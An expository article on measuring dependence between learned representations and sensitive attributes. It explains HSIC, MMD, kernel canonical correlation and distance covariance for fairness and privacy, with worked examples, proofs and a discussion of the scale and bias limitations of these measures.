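# Measuring dependence between learned representations and sensitive attributes: HSIC, kernel canonical correlation and maximal correlation

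## Independence between a representation and a sensitive attribute

In machine learning, a representation is a vector of numbers that a model computes from an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a census record, for later models to use in place of the original. The part of the model that computes it is called the encoder. Representations tend to contain more information than intended. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary networks to find fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Separate classifiers could then predict the patient's sex from the internal representation with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

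Researchers in fairness and privacy want encoders whose output reveals nothing about such an attribute. This requires a dependence measure, a single number for how strongly the representation and the attribute depend on each other. The encoder is trained to reduce this number, and an auditor can report it afterwards. The main candidates are the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), maximal correlation, kernel canonical correlation (KCC) and some simplified relatives. All of them compare functions of the representation with functions of the attribute, but they differ in which functions they allow.

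An encoder turns an input X into a representation Z, and S is the sensitive attribute. A downstream predictor h takes only Z and outputs a decision Ŷ = h(Z), for instance whether to grant a loan. The people who train the encoder often do not know what h will be, so any protection for S has to be a property of Z itself. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from this situation, in which third parties with unknown objectives use the representation.

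A representation Z is independent of a sensitive attribute S if the distribution of Z is the same for every value of S. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) notes that privacy researchers call this property perfect privacy or perfect secrecy, while fairness researchers call it a zero demographic parity gap. More recently, work on concept erasure has pursued the same goal for existing language models, changing their representations after training so that the representations no longer reveal a chosen attribute.

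### Demographic parity and equalized odds

Demographic parity means equal rates of each decision across groups. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups,

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1).

The approval rate in group s is the average of h(z) over the distribution of Z in that group. If two groups have the same distribution of Z, their approval rates are equal for any h. This h can be a linear function, a deep network or a rule that tosses a coin for borderline cases, provided that the coin toss is independent of S.

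*Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models* (2019) proves the same result using mutual information, I, which is non-negative and equals zero exactly when two variables are independent. The prediction Ŷ depends on S only through Z, and processing Z cannot add information about S (the data processing inequality). So if Z is independent of S, then 0 ≤ I(S;Ŷ) ≤ I(S;Z) = 0.

The converse also holds. For any region A of the representation space, there is a predictor h that approves exactly the people whose Z falls in A. If every such predictor satisfies parity, then Z is equally likely to fall in any given region in both groups, so Z is independent of the sensitive attribute. An encoder's owner who wants parity from every possible user's predictor therefore has to aim for full independence.

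The guarantee has two conditions. First, the predictor must use Z alone, so the guarantee no longer applies if a bank adds the applicant's postcode or sets a different threshold for each group. Second, independence must hold in the population where the predictor is used, because it depends on the population as well as the encoder. Parikh and colleagues trained encoders on data in which both groups had the same rate of positive labels, then evaluated them on populations where the rates were increasingly different. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, although the encoder was unchanged. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) argues more generally that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the data distribution at the time of use.

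Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call parity seriously flawed for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, so long as the percentages match. Parity also rules out the perfect predictor whenever the true label Y is correlated with S. The resulting error has a lower bound. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of positive labels in the two groups, and let p be the approval rate, which parity requires to be the same for both. The error rate in group s is at least |π_s − p|, so the two error rates add up to at least |π₀ − π₁|. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other would repay a loan, any predictor with parity has error rates that add up to at least 20 percentage points, and all of that error may fall on one group.

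Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which requires Ŷ and S to be independent given Y. For binary decisions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The perfect predictor Ŷ = Y always satisfies it. By the earlier argument, if Z and S are independent among people with the same label, every predictor built on Z alone satisfies equalized odds.

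When the groups differ in their rates of positive labels, plain independence and independence given the label conflict. Parikh and colleagues tested both on a Dutch dataset from which they had removed half of the positive examples in the lower-rate group. Enforcing plain independence cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31 and lowered task AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71. Enforcing independence given the label left task AUROC at 0.89 and the equalized-odds gap at 0.03. They conclude that plain independence is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. That seems right when label rates differ and the main concern is error rates, but it applies less to privacy, where the goal is to hide S.

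The measurement problem is much the same either way. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, handle the conditional version by computing their dependence measure separately among examples that share a label Y. This works when Y takes a few values, but conditional independence is much harder to test when Y is continuous.

### From zero covariance to independence

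A representation Z can depend on a sensitive attribute S even when their covariance, the obvious first check, is zero. For example, let S be a fair coin flip. When S = 0, Z is a single number drawn from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. When S = 1, Z is drawn from N(0,4), which has the same mean but a variance of 4.

For a binary attribute with P(S=1) = 1/2, Cov(Z,S) is a quarter of the difference between the group means. Both means are 0, so the covariance is 0. A logistic regression of S on Z also fails to detect dependence, since by symmetry its best slope is zero.

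Yet S leaks. Values far from zero are more likely to come from the wider distribution, and Bayes' rule gives

P(S = 1 | Z = z) = 1 / (1 + 2·exp(−3z²/8)).

The probability that S = 1 given z is 1/3 at z = 0 and about 0.94 at z = 3. The best rule guesses S = 1 when |z| exceeds roughly 1.36 and S = 0 otherwise. It is correct 66% of the time, against 50% for a blind guess. A lender that approved applicants by this rule would approve about 50% of the group with S = 1 and 17% of the group with S = 0, a parity gap of 32 points, even though the representation is uncorrelated with S.

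S is mean independent of Z if the average of S is the same at every value of Z. Independence implies mean independence, which implies zero covariance, but neither converse holds in general.

Zero covariance does not imply mean independence. For example, let Z take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let S = Z². The covariance of Z and S is zero because the contributions from Z = −1 and Z = 1 cancel. But S is not mean independent of Z, because the average of S is 0 when Z = 0 and 1 otherwise.

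An example from *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti, 2021) separates the upper two. In it, U has a standard normal distribution, part of the attribute is sin(πU/6), and the encoder observes cos(πU/6) plus a trace of noise. Flipping the sign of U flips the sign of the sine but leaves the cosine unchanged, so at any given cosine, this part of the attribute is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average is zero. But squared sine and squared cosine add to 1, so the observed cosine determines the magnitude of the sine almost exactly. If the observed cosine is 0.87, for example, the sine is close to 0.5 or −0.5.

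Mean independence is asymmetric, unlike uncorrelatedness and full independence. In the coin example, Z is mean independent of S because both groups average 0, but S is not mean independent of Z. When S is binary, mean independence of S from Z is equivalent to full independence, since the average of a 0/1 variable is the probability that it equals 1. Mistaking this condition for full independence is therefore a problem mainly for attributes with more than two values, such as age.

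Adversarial training is a common way to remove information about S from a representation Z. One network is trained to predict S from Z, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. If the adversary minimises squared error, its best prediction is the conditional average E[S|Z], and its expected error is Var(S) − Var(E[S|Z]). As Sadeghi and colleagues prove, the encoder reaches its optimum at mean independence, where E[S|Z] is constant. Further training does not push it to remove any other dependence between Z and S.

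Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, aim for mean independence, using an adversary scored by correlation. They acknowledge that the variance of the attribute may still depend on the features, but they infer that a yes-or-no prediction made from such features is fully independent of the attribute. That inference is sound for a binary attribute but not for a continuous one. Suppose a rule approves equal numbers of people aged 20 and 70 and rejects everyone aged 45. The average age is 45 in both groups, so age is mean independent of the decision, even though it completely determines the decision.

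Monotone measures also miss some dependence, because they respond only to a general tendency of two variables to rise or fall together. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) describes a method that reorders a ranking until a monotone measure of dependence between position and attribute is small. Other measures fell as well, but HSIC and distance correlation, which respond to non-monotone dependence, stayed above zero.

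### Test functions

Covariance failed on the coin example only because it compared Z itself with S. Comparing Z² with S gives a covariance of (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Squaring is an example of a test function, also called a witness function: a function of Z or of S that exposes dependence through a nonzero covariance. The general criterion is that Z and S are independent exactly when

Cov(f(Z), g(S)) = 0 for all bounded measurable functions f and g.

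A representation Z and a sensitive attribute S are independent exactly when f(Z) and g(S) have zero covariance for all measurable functions f and g, where "measurable" excludes only functions too pathological to average. If Z and S are independent, the average of f(Z)g(S) is the product of the averages, so every covariance is zero. Conversely, suppose every covariance is zero. Let f be 1 when Z lies in a region A and 0 otherwise, and define g the same way for S and a region B. Zero covariance then gives P(Z in A and S in B) = P(Z in A)·P(S in B). Since this holds for every A and B, Z and S are independent by definition. Gretton, Fukumizu and Sriperumbudur (2009) quote a version in *Discussion of: Brownian Distance Covariance* for which bounded continuous functions suffice.

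The rungs of the ladder differ in how many functions one tries. In the table, Z and S are single numbers with finite variance.

| Functions of Z | Functions of S | If every covariance is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Z itself | S itself | Z and S are uncorrelated |
| all bounded functions | S itself | S is mean independent of Z |
| Z itself | all bounded functions | Z is mean independent of S |
| all bounded functions | all bounded functions | Z and S are independent |

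The second row is essentially a theorem of Adeli and colleagues. The proof uses f(Z) = E[S|Z]. The covariance of f(Z) with S equals the variance of f(Z), so if the covariance is zero, f(Z) must be constant.

The same scheme covers decisions, because a yes-or-no predictor h is a bounded function of Z. For a binary S, the covariance of h with S is P(S=0)·P(S=1) times the signed difference in approval rates between the two groups. A demographic parity gap is therefore a rescaled covariance for one particular test function, h.

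### Kernels, and how to combine the covariances

It is impossible to test every bounded function on real data, and doing so would not show whether Z and S are dependent. If all the values of Z in a sample are distinct, some function f maps each one to the matching value of S. The sample correlation between f(Z) and S is then exactly 1, even if Z and S are independent. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, give this as the reason for requiring smooth functions, and they acknowledge that this means assuming any real dependence is smooth as well.

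Kernels are the usual way to impose smoothness. A kernel is a similarity function k(z,z') that equals an inner product of feature vectors, ⟨φ(z), φ(z')⟩. For single numbers, k(z,z') = (1 + zz')² expands to 1 + 2zz' + z²z'², which is the inner product for the feature vector φ(z) = (1, √2·z, z²). The Gaussian kernel exp(−(z−z')²/2σ²) has a bandwidth σ that sets how close two points must be to count as similar, and it corresponds to infinitely many features. The computations need only the values of k, so the features never have to be written out.

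Each kernel generates a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). These are the functions of the form f(z) = ⟨f, φ(z)⟩: weighted sums of the features, or equivalently weighted sums of bumps k(zᵢ, ·) centred on various points, together with their limits. The space comes with a norm ‖f‖ that penalises roughness. With the Gaussian kernel,

|f(z) − f(z')| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2 − 2k(z,z')),

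and the right-hand side is small when z and z' are close. A function of norm 1 cannot jump between neighbouring points, and one that threads its way through every point of a noisy sample needs a very large norm.

Depending on the kernel, the restriction can make the test miss some kinds of dependence. The average of the features (1, √2·z, z²) records only the mean and mean square of a distribution. This is enough for the coin example, where the mean squares are 1 and 4. But if N(0,4) is replaced with a variable that equals +1 or −1 with equal probability, both groups have mean 0 and mean square 1. This kernel then cannot separate them, even though Z identifies which group a person belongs to. A characteristic kernel is one whose average feature vector determines the whole distribution, and the Gaussian kernel is characteristic. Gretton and colleagues explain that when the kernels on both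 variables are characteristic, checking RKHS functions of norm at most 1 is enough, because their covariances all vanish only if the variables are independent.

There are several ways to combine the covariances between f(Z) and g(S) into one number. One is to take the largest covariance attainable with functions of norm 1. Another is to sum the squared covariances over all pairs of kernel features, which gives HSIC. A third is to divide each covariance by the standard deviations of f(Z) and g(S) and take the largest resulting correlation. This gives KCC if the functions come from an RKHS, and maximal correlation if all functions of finite variance are allowed. Sadeghi and colleagues use a variant of HSIC that needs less computation, applying a kernel to S and leaving the coordinates of Z as they are.

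### Three questions about a dependence measure

Papers in this area often recommend a measure because it captures "all modes of dependence". Sadeghi and colleagues use the phrase to mean "all types of linear and non-linear relations", as opposed to "only linear or monotonic relations". The phrase describes which relations a measure can detect. Protection involves more than this, though readers of a paper on fairness or privacy may well take the phrase as a promise of it.

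The definition addresses whether a measure of dependence is zero only when Z and S are independent. Covariance does not meet this condition, because it is zero in the coin example even though Z and S are dependent. HSIC meets it when the kernels are characteristic.

**Does a small value limit what any predictor can recover?** This question matters more in practice, because exact zero is rarely achievable. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) describes a theoretical obstacle. Many encoders are deterministic networks with injective activation functions, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Such a step can in principle be undone, so it removes no information about S. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the strongest probe (a classifier trained to recover S from Z) had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.58 even against the best methods.

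Even if a measure is zero exactly when Z and S are independent, a small value does not necessarily mean that the dependence is weak. For example, HSIC divided by a million is zero in exactly the same cases, but its other values are a million times smaller. For mutual information, *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) observes that the data processing inequality limits the information a decision contains about S, I(Ŷ;S) ≤ I(Z;S), but that this alone does not bound the parity gap. Bounding the gap requires a further inequality that relates it to mutual information, and *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) uses one that covers every downstream model. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) calls this kind of guarantee a demographic parity certificate, meaning an upper bound on the disparity of any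 classifier that uses the representation.

Researchers estimate these measures from finite samples, so a small value in the sample may not be small in the population. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* therefore distinguishes a certificate for the sample in hand from one for the population that later users will draw on. If a probe recovers S, the representation leaks at least that much information about S, up to sampling error. But a probe may fail only because it is the wrong kind, as logistic regression does on the coin example however many observations it gets. Probes therefore cannot establish an upper limit on leakage, which must also hold for predictors that nobody has trained yet.

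## The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

In 2005, Arthur Gretton, Olivier Bousquet, Alex Smola and Bernhard Schölkopf introduced HSIC, the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of kernel features of a representation Z and a sensitive attribute S. Researchers use it to test for independence, select features, penalise unfair predictions and erase attributes from embeddings. The two kernels determine which features enter the sum, so HSIC is a family of measures. Some kernels make it zero only when Z and S are independent, while others reduce it to a squared covariance.

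### From features to a single number

The polynomial kernel (1 + zz')² for Z has features 1, √2·z and z². A binary S can be one-hot encoded as the vector (1 − S, S), which gives each category its own 0/1 coordinate. The linear kernel on this vector, l(s,s'), equals 1 when s and s' match and 0 otherwise.

Three features of Z and two features of S give six covariances. In the coin example (variance 1 when S = 0, variance 4 when S = 1), four are zero, because a constant has no covariance with anything and Z has mean 0 in both groups. The other two are Cov(Z², S) = 0.75 and Cov(Z², 1 − S) = −0.75. Their squares sum to 1.125, which is the HSIC of Z and S for these two kernels.

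The general definition works the same way. Let φ(z) be the feature vector of the kernel k on Z, and ψ(s) that of the kernel l on S. The cross-covariance operator is

C = E[(φ(Z) − E φ(Z)) ⊗ (ψ(S) − E ψ(S))],

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first vector by every entry of the second. With finitely many features, C is an ordinary matrix of covariances. With infinitely many, it is an operator that turns functions of S into functions of Z, and it satisfies ⟨f, Cg⟩ = Cov(f(Z), g(S)) for every f and g in the two kernels' function spaces (RKHSs). The squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm extends the sum of squared matrix entries to such operators:

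HSIC(Z,S) = ‖C‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(φᵢ(Z), ψⱼ(S))².

HSIC equals the sum of the squared singular values of the cross-covariance operator C. The largest singular value is the largest covariance between a function of one variable and a function of the other when both functions have norm 1.

Nobody can list infinitely many features, but the kernels make this unnecessary. Draw a second person (Z',S') independently from the same population. The square of a covariance is the covariance multiplied by itself, and the second factor can just as well refer to the second person. Summing over i and j then turns the products of features into inner products, so

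HSIC(Z,S) = E[k̃(Z,Z') · l̃(S,S')],

where k̃ and l̃ are the kernels after subtracting the average feature vectors. Multiplying out gives the formula that Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, take as their definition:

HSIC(Z,S) = E[k(Z,Z') l(S,S')] + E[k(Z,Z')] · E[l(S,S')] − 2·E[ E[k(Z,Z') | Z] · E[l(S,S') | S] ].

In the last term, Z and S belong to the same person, and each inner average runs over the rest of the population. HSIC is large when people with similar representations tend to have more similar attributes than they would if Z and S were independent.

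### Binary attributes and maximum mean discrepancy

For a binary attribute, HSIC reduces to a distance between the two groups. Let p = P(S = 1), and let μ₀ and μ₁ be the average feature vectors of Z in the two groups. As with approval rates earlier, a covariance with a 0/1 attribute is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means, so

Cov(φᵢ(Z), S) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ᵢ − μ₀ᵢ).

The covariance with 1 − S is the same number with the opposite sign. Squaring both and adding over i gives

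HSIC(Z,S) = 2p²(1 − p)² · ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² = 2p²(1 − p)² · MMD².

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the distance between the average kernel features of two distributions. It also has a formula that needs only kernel values. If Z₀ and Z₀' are independent draws from the first group and Z₁ and Z₁' from the second,

MMD² = E k(Z₀,Z₀') + E k(Z₁,Z₁') − 2·E k(Z₀,Z₁).

The coin example has an exact answer for the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. The difference between two independent normal draws with mean 0 is itself normal, and if its variance is v, the average kernel value is 1/√(1 + v). The variance is 2 for two people from the narrow group, 8 for two from the wide group and 5 for one from each. Therefore

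MMD² = 1/√3 + 1/3 − 2/√6 ≈ 0.094,

and with p = 1/2, HSIC is an eighth of that, about 0.012. A linear kernel on Z has only one feature, Z itself, whose average is 0 in both groups. Its MMD and its HSIC are both exactly 0.

The difference μ₀ − μ₁ is also a function of z, and it shows where the two groups differ. In the coin example it equals 0.71·exp(−z²/4) − 0.45·exp(−z²/10), which is positive near zero, where the narrow group has more people, and negative once |z| exceeds about 1.75. The best rule for guessing S switches at |z| = 1.36, where the two groups' densities are equal. The thresholds differ because μ₀ − μ₁ is a smoothed version of the difference between those densities.

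### Why zero implies independence for characteristic kernels

If Z and S are independent, every covariance in the sum is zero, so HSIC is zero for any pair of kernels. The converse, that zero HSIC implies independence, requires characteristic kernels. Gretton's *A simpler condition for consistency of a kernel independence test* (2015) gives a short proof that adapts a lemma from Russell Lyons's 2013 work on distance covariance. The proof first replaces the kernel features of S with arbitrary sets of attribute values, then does the same for Z.

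Suppose HSIC is zero. Pick any function f in the RKHS of Z, and for each set B of attribute values define

ν(B) = Cov(f(Z), 1[S in B]),

where 1[S in B] is 1 if S lies in B and 0 otherwise. This ν is a signed measure: it assigns a number to each set, as a probability distribution does, but the number may be negative. Averaging the features ψ under ν gives Cov(f(Z), ψ(S)), which is zero because HSIC is zero. The total mass of ν is zero too, since f(Z) has no covariance with a constant. So the positive and negative parts of ν have equal mass, and after rescaling they are two probability distributions with the same average feature vector. A characteristic kernel allows this only if the two are identical, in which case they cancel and ν is zero. Hence f(Z) has zero covariance with 1[S in B] for every f and every B.

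Now fix B, and for each region A of the representation space define

ν(A) = P(Z in A and S in B) − P(Z in A)·P(S in B).

Integrating φ against this measure gives Cov(φ(Z), 1[S in B]), which is zero by the first half of the proof. The total mass is again zero, so ν(A) = 0 for every A by the same reasoning. Since this holds for every B, Z and S are independent.

Gretton's version assumes that the kernels are translation-invariant (they depend only on z − z') and go to zero at large distances. It needs these assumptions because it relies on a theorem about all signed measures, including those whose total mass is not zero. In 2018, Zoltán Szabó and Bharath Sriperumbudur proved the result without these assumptions, for bounded characteristic kernels on a broad class of spaces. *Kernel-based independence and mean independence tests for weakly dependent data* (Diz-Castro, Febrero-Bande and González-Manteiga,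 2026) gives the weakest conditions so far, requiring only that both kernels are characteristic and that the relevant averages of features exist.

An older, stronger condition required the product k·l to be characteristic on pairs (z,s), meaning that it can distinguish any two joint distributions. This is more than HSIC requires, because HSIC compares a joint distribution only with the product of its own marginals.

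The Laplace kernel, like the Gaussian, is characteristic. Gretton and colleagues cite the general criterion that a translation-invariant kernel's Fourier spectrum must cover every frequency. For a categorical attribute, a linear kernel on a one-hot encoding is enough, because the average one-hot vector lists the category probabilities. A linear kernel is not enough if three ethnic groups are coded as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, because the average code does not determine the three probabilities.

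Both kernels have to be characteristic. In Gretton's counterexample, points are distributed uniformly on a circle, with Z as the horizontal coordinate and S as the vertical one. The kernel on Z is characteristic and the kernel on S is linear. S has mean 0 at every value of Z, so HSIC is 0 even though Z determines the absolute value of S. Diz-Castro and colleagues prove the general rule that, with a characteristic kernel on Z and a linear kernel on S, HSIC is zero exactly when S is mean independent of Z.

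### Estimating HSIC from a sample

For a sample of n people, let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values k(zᵢ,zⱼ), and L the matrix of values l(sᵢ,sⱼ). Let H be the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries all equal 1/n. Multiplying by H on both sides subtracts row and column means, which centres the features. The usual estimate is

tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This trace equals the sum over all pairs (i,j) of the centred kernel value for Z times the centred kernel value for S, so it is the sample version of E[k̃·l̃]. Some authors divide by n² instead, including Ramdas and Wehbe (2015), in *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*. At n = 100 the two versions differ by 2%.

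Suppose four people have Z equal to −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the outer two have S = 1. After centring, the one-hot kernel on S is 1/2 for pairs in the same group and −1/2 for pairs in different groups. With the kernel exp(−d²/2) on Z, the HSIC estimate is 0.208. It is positive only because it includes the four comparisons of a person with themselves, which contribute 0.222, while the comparisons between different people contribute −0.014.

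This is an extreme case of a general upward bias. Sampling error makes the estimated covariances too high or too low, but squaring turns errors in both directions into positive contributions. Ramdas and Wehbe write the expected estimate as the true HSIC plus the expected squared error of the estimated operator. When Z and S are independent and k(z,z) = l(s,s) = 1, the bias of the (n − 1)² version works out to

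(1 − E k(Z,Z')) · (1 − E l(S,S')) / (n − 1).

For a representation with the same overall distribution as in the coin example but no dependence on S, the formula gives an average estimate of 0.284/(n − 1). With 25 people, this is 0.012, the same as the true HSIC of the coin example, where S does leak. With 1,000 people, it is 0.0003.

An unbiased estimate averages only over distinct people, but it can be negative. Ramdas and Wehbe instead shrink the estimated operator towards zero. They show that the ideal fraction to remove is the expected squared error divided by the expected value of the uncorrected estimate, though in practice this fraction must also be estimated. The error of the uncorrected estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n, and Gretton and colleagues point out that this rate does not depend on the number of dimensions.

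The bias can also matter in training, because encoders usually learn from small batches. In the formula above, the bias falls as E k(Z,Z') rises, so an encoder can lower a biased penalty by pulling all its outputs closer together, without necessarily removing information about S.

### Conflicting claims in the fairness literature

Papers on fairness disagree about what HSIC detects. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) write in *Fair Kernel Learning* that it is zero exactly when there is "no second-order dependence" between predictions and sensitive variables. Baharlouei, Beirami and colleagues (2019) group HSIC with Pearson correlation in *Rényi Fair Inference* as measures "which only capture linear dependence". But Liu and Ruan say that characteristic kernels enable HSIC "to capture all modes of dependence".

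The theorem above shows that Liu and Ruan are right about characteristic kernels, for which HSIC is zero only at independence. The other two statements hold for linear kernels, where HSIC is the sum of squared entries of the ordinary covariance matrix. As Ramdas and Wehbe note, a zero covariance matrix implies independence only for jointly Gaussian variables.

In context, the 2017 statement is less of a mistake than it looks. Pérez-Suay and colleagues are describing a linear regression method with a linear version of HSIC, and they say that the next section of their paper uses kernels to extend the approach to higher-order dependence. That extension is only partial, because it applies a kernel to the inputs and to the sensitive variables, but the predictions still enter the penalty linearly. By the rule that Diz-Castro and colleagues prove, such a penalty can at best make the predictions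 mean independent of S. If a model's scores had equal averages but different variances in the two groups, as in the coin example, the penalty would be zero.

Baharlouei and colleagues concede in the body of their paper that universal kernels, including the Gaussian, can fix the problem, but they warn of "computational intractability". This warning seems overstated, because the trace formula needs about n² kernel evaluations, which is demanding for a million people at once but manageable for a training batch of a thousand. They also object, correctly, that HSIC is not normalised.

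An HSIC value is hard to interpret unless its author names both kernels. *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) includes HSIC among the fairness metrics in its software toolbox and introduces it as a measure of statistical dependence, but the formula given is the squared covariance between the attribute and the prediction. The paper states that the kernel is linear, so the label is technically correct. The same list contains a metric called "disparate mistreatment", which for a numerically coded attribute is the same squared covariance with n in place of n − 1. Someone who reads only the name HSIC could take a value of zero as evidence of independence, when it shows only that the attribute and the prediction are uncorrelated.

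### Why the size of HSIC is not a scale of dependence

Even with characteristic kernels, HSIC does not measure how strong a dependence is. The table shows its value in the coin example for several kernels on Z, with the one-hot kernel on S throughout. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2σ²), with bandwidth σ.

| Kernel on Z | HSIC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| (1 + zz')² | 1.125 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.0021 |
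| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.012 |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 0.000075 |

The data are the same in every row, so the best predictor of S is always right 66% of the time. All three Gaussian kernels are characteristic. When σ is very small, almost no pairs of people count as similar, and when σ is very large, almost all pairs do, so in both cases the kernel values carry little information about who resembles whom.

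Changing the bandwidth is equivalent to rescaling the representation. Dividing Z by 10 while keeping σ = 1 gives the value in the last row, and dividing it by 100 gives about 0.000000008. This rescaling removes no information about S, because any later predictor can reverse it. An encoder trained to minimise HSIC at a fixed bandwidth can therefore make the penalty small by shrinking its output.

Rescaling can also give a strong and a weak leak the same HSIC. Suppose one representation is the coin example divided by 10. In another, Z is N(0,1) when S = 0 and N(0,1.117) when S = 1, so the two groups are almost indistinguishable. With σ = 1, both representations have an HSIC of about 0.000075, but the best predictor of S is right 66% of the time on the first and 51% on the second.

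Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that no function can convert HSIC into mutual information when the Gaussian kernels are fixed. They take two pairs of dependent variables with different mutual information. Shrinking one variable in a pair moves the pair's HSIC continuously towards zero, so they can bring both pairs to the same small positive HSIC. Rescaling is reversible, so it doesn't change either pair's mutual information. The two pairs then have the same HSIC but different mutual information.

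With characteristic kernels, both measures are zero exactly when the variables are independent. But different representations may maximise them, since HSIC may favour one that suits the kernel over one that retains more information. Simai and colleagues raise this objection to Obliviator, the erasure method of Akbari and colleagues, which maximises HSIC to preserve useful content. Simai and colleagues still use HSIC as the penalty for removing the attribute, arguing that all that matters there is whether HSIC reaches zero. That is correct for the ideal solution, but training usually stops at a small positive value, which also has the scale problem.

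A common remedy is to set σ to the median distance between points in the sample. In one simulation, Simai and colleagues recompute this median for every batch. Shrinking the whole representation then has no effect on HSIC, because σ shrinks with it. Other reversible changes can still lower HSIC. If an encoder adds a noise coordinate with a very wide spread, the median distance grows and the coordinate that leaks S contributes less to HSIC, even though a predictor can ignore the noise.

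HSIC also depends on group sizes through the factor p²(1 − p)², which is 0.0625 when the groups are equal and 0.0023 when one group makes up 5% of the population. If the two distributions in the coin example stay the same, this change in group size lowers HSIC from 0.012 to 0.0004. The largest parity gap that a predictor can produce is still 32 percentage points, because it depends only on the distributions within the groups. MMD is therefore more informative to report when one group is a small minority.

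HSIC also gives little weight to dependence that varies rapidly with z. Wang, Yan and Du (2023), in *Interpretation and visualization of distance covariance through additive decomposition of correlations formula*, rewrite HSIC as

HSIC(Z,S) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢσⱼ · corr(φᵢ(Z), ψⱼ(S))²,

where the features are now uncorrelated with one another and have variance 1, and λᵢ and σⱼ are weights that come from the kernels. In their examples, the more complex features have the smaller weights. They regard this as an advantage, since correlations between complex features are hard to interpret and often due to chance.

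The small weights are a risk for someone trying to hide an attribute. Suppose Z has the N(0,1) density multiplied by 1 + sin(6z) in one group and by 1 − sin(6z) in the other, so that the groups occupy alternating narrow bands. A predictor that uses the bands predicts S correctly 82% of the time. With the kernel exp(−d²/2), MMD² is (2/√3)·(exp(−12) − exp(−36)), and HSIC is about 0.0000009. This leak is much stronger than in the coin example, but its HSIC is about 13,000 times smaller.

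Liu and Ruan found a related problem in feature selection, where researchers choose the set of features with the highest HSIC with a target. In their counterexample, the target is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of two features is also +1 or −1. The features are independent given the target. Suppose the first matches the target 90% of the time and the second 80%. With the kernel exp(−d²) on the features and the one-hot kernel on the target, HSIC is 0.157 for the first feature alone and 0.125 for the two together, so maximising HSIC discards the second feature.

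But the second feature is informative. The first feature alone predicts the target with 90% confidence, which rises to 97% if the second feature agrees with it and falls to 69% if it disagrees. Liu and Ruan prove that such distributions exist for a wide range of kernels, including characteristic ones. The same numbers apply if the target is a sensitive attribute S and the features are coordinates of a representation, so adding a coordinate can lower HSIC while revealing more about S. By the data processing inequality, adding a coordinate can never lower mutual information.

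### Distance covariance and distance correlation

Statisticians developed a closely related measure separately. Gábor Székely, Maria Rizzo and Nail Bakirov introduced distance covariance in 2007. Its squared form has the same formula as HSIC, with distances in place of kernel values:

dCov²(Z,S) = E[|Z − Z'|·|S − S'|] + E|Z − Z'| · E|S − S'| − 2·E[ E[|Z − Z'| | Z] · E[|S − S'| | S] ].

Gretton and colleagues wrote in 2009, before the connection to HSIC was clear, that interpreting distance covariance as a kernel statistic was not straightforward. HSIC with a translation-invariant kernel is a weighted average, over all frequencies, of the squared difference between the Fourier transforms of the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Distance covariance has a similar form, but its total weight is infinite, so the theorem behind the HSIC formula does not apply.

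Dino Sejdinovic and colleagues resolved the question in 2013. Every kernel generates a squared distance between feature vectors, d(z,z') = k(z,z) + k(z',z') − 2k(z,z'). Centring removes the first two terms, which each depend on only one of the points, and leaves −2 times the centred kernel. The same happens for S, and the two factors of −2 multiply to 4. In the form that Wang and colleagues give,

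dCov²(Z,S) = 4·HSIC(Z,S)

whenever the distances come from the kernels in this way. They show that the equality also holds exactly for the sample estimates. The kernel behind ordinary distance is k(z,z') = (|z| + |z'| − |z − z'|)/2, which is characteristic. Distance covariance is therefore zero only at independence, provided that the variables have finite means. The Gaussian kernel does not need that condition, because its values never exceed 1.

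The choice between HSIC and distance covariance can still affect how easily one detects dependence. Gretton and colleagues compared the two on pairs of variables that were dependent but uncorrelated, with 128 to 2,048 observations. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel matched or outperformed distance covariance in every experiment, with the largest advantage in small samples. These results come from one artificial benchmark, so they do not establish a general ranking.

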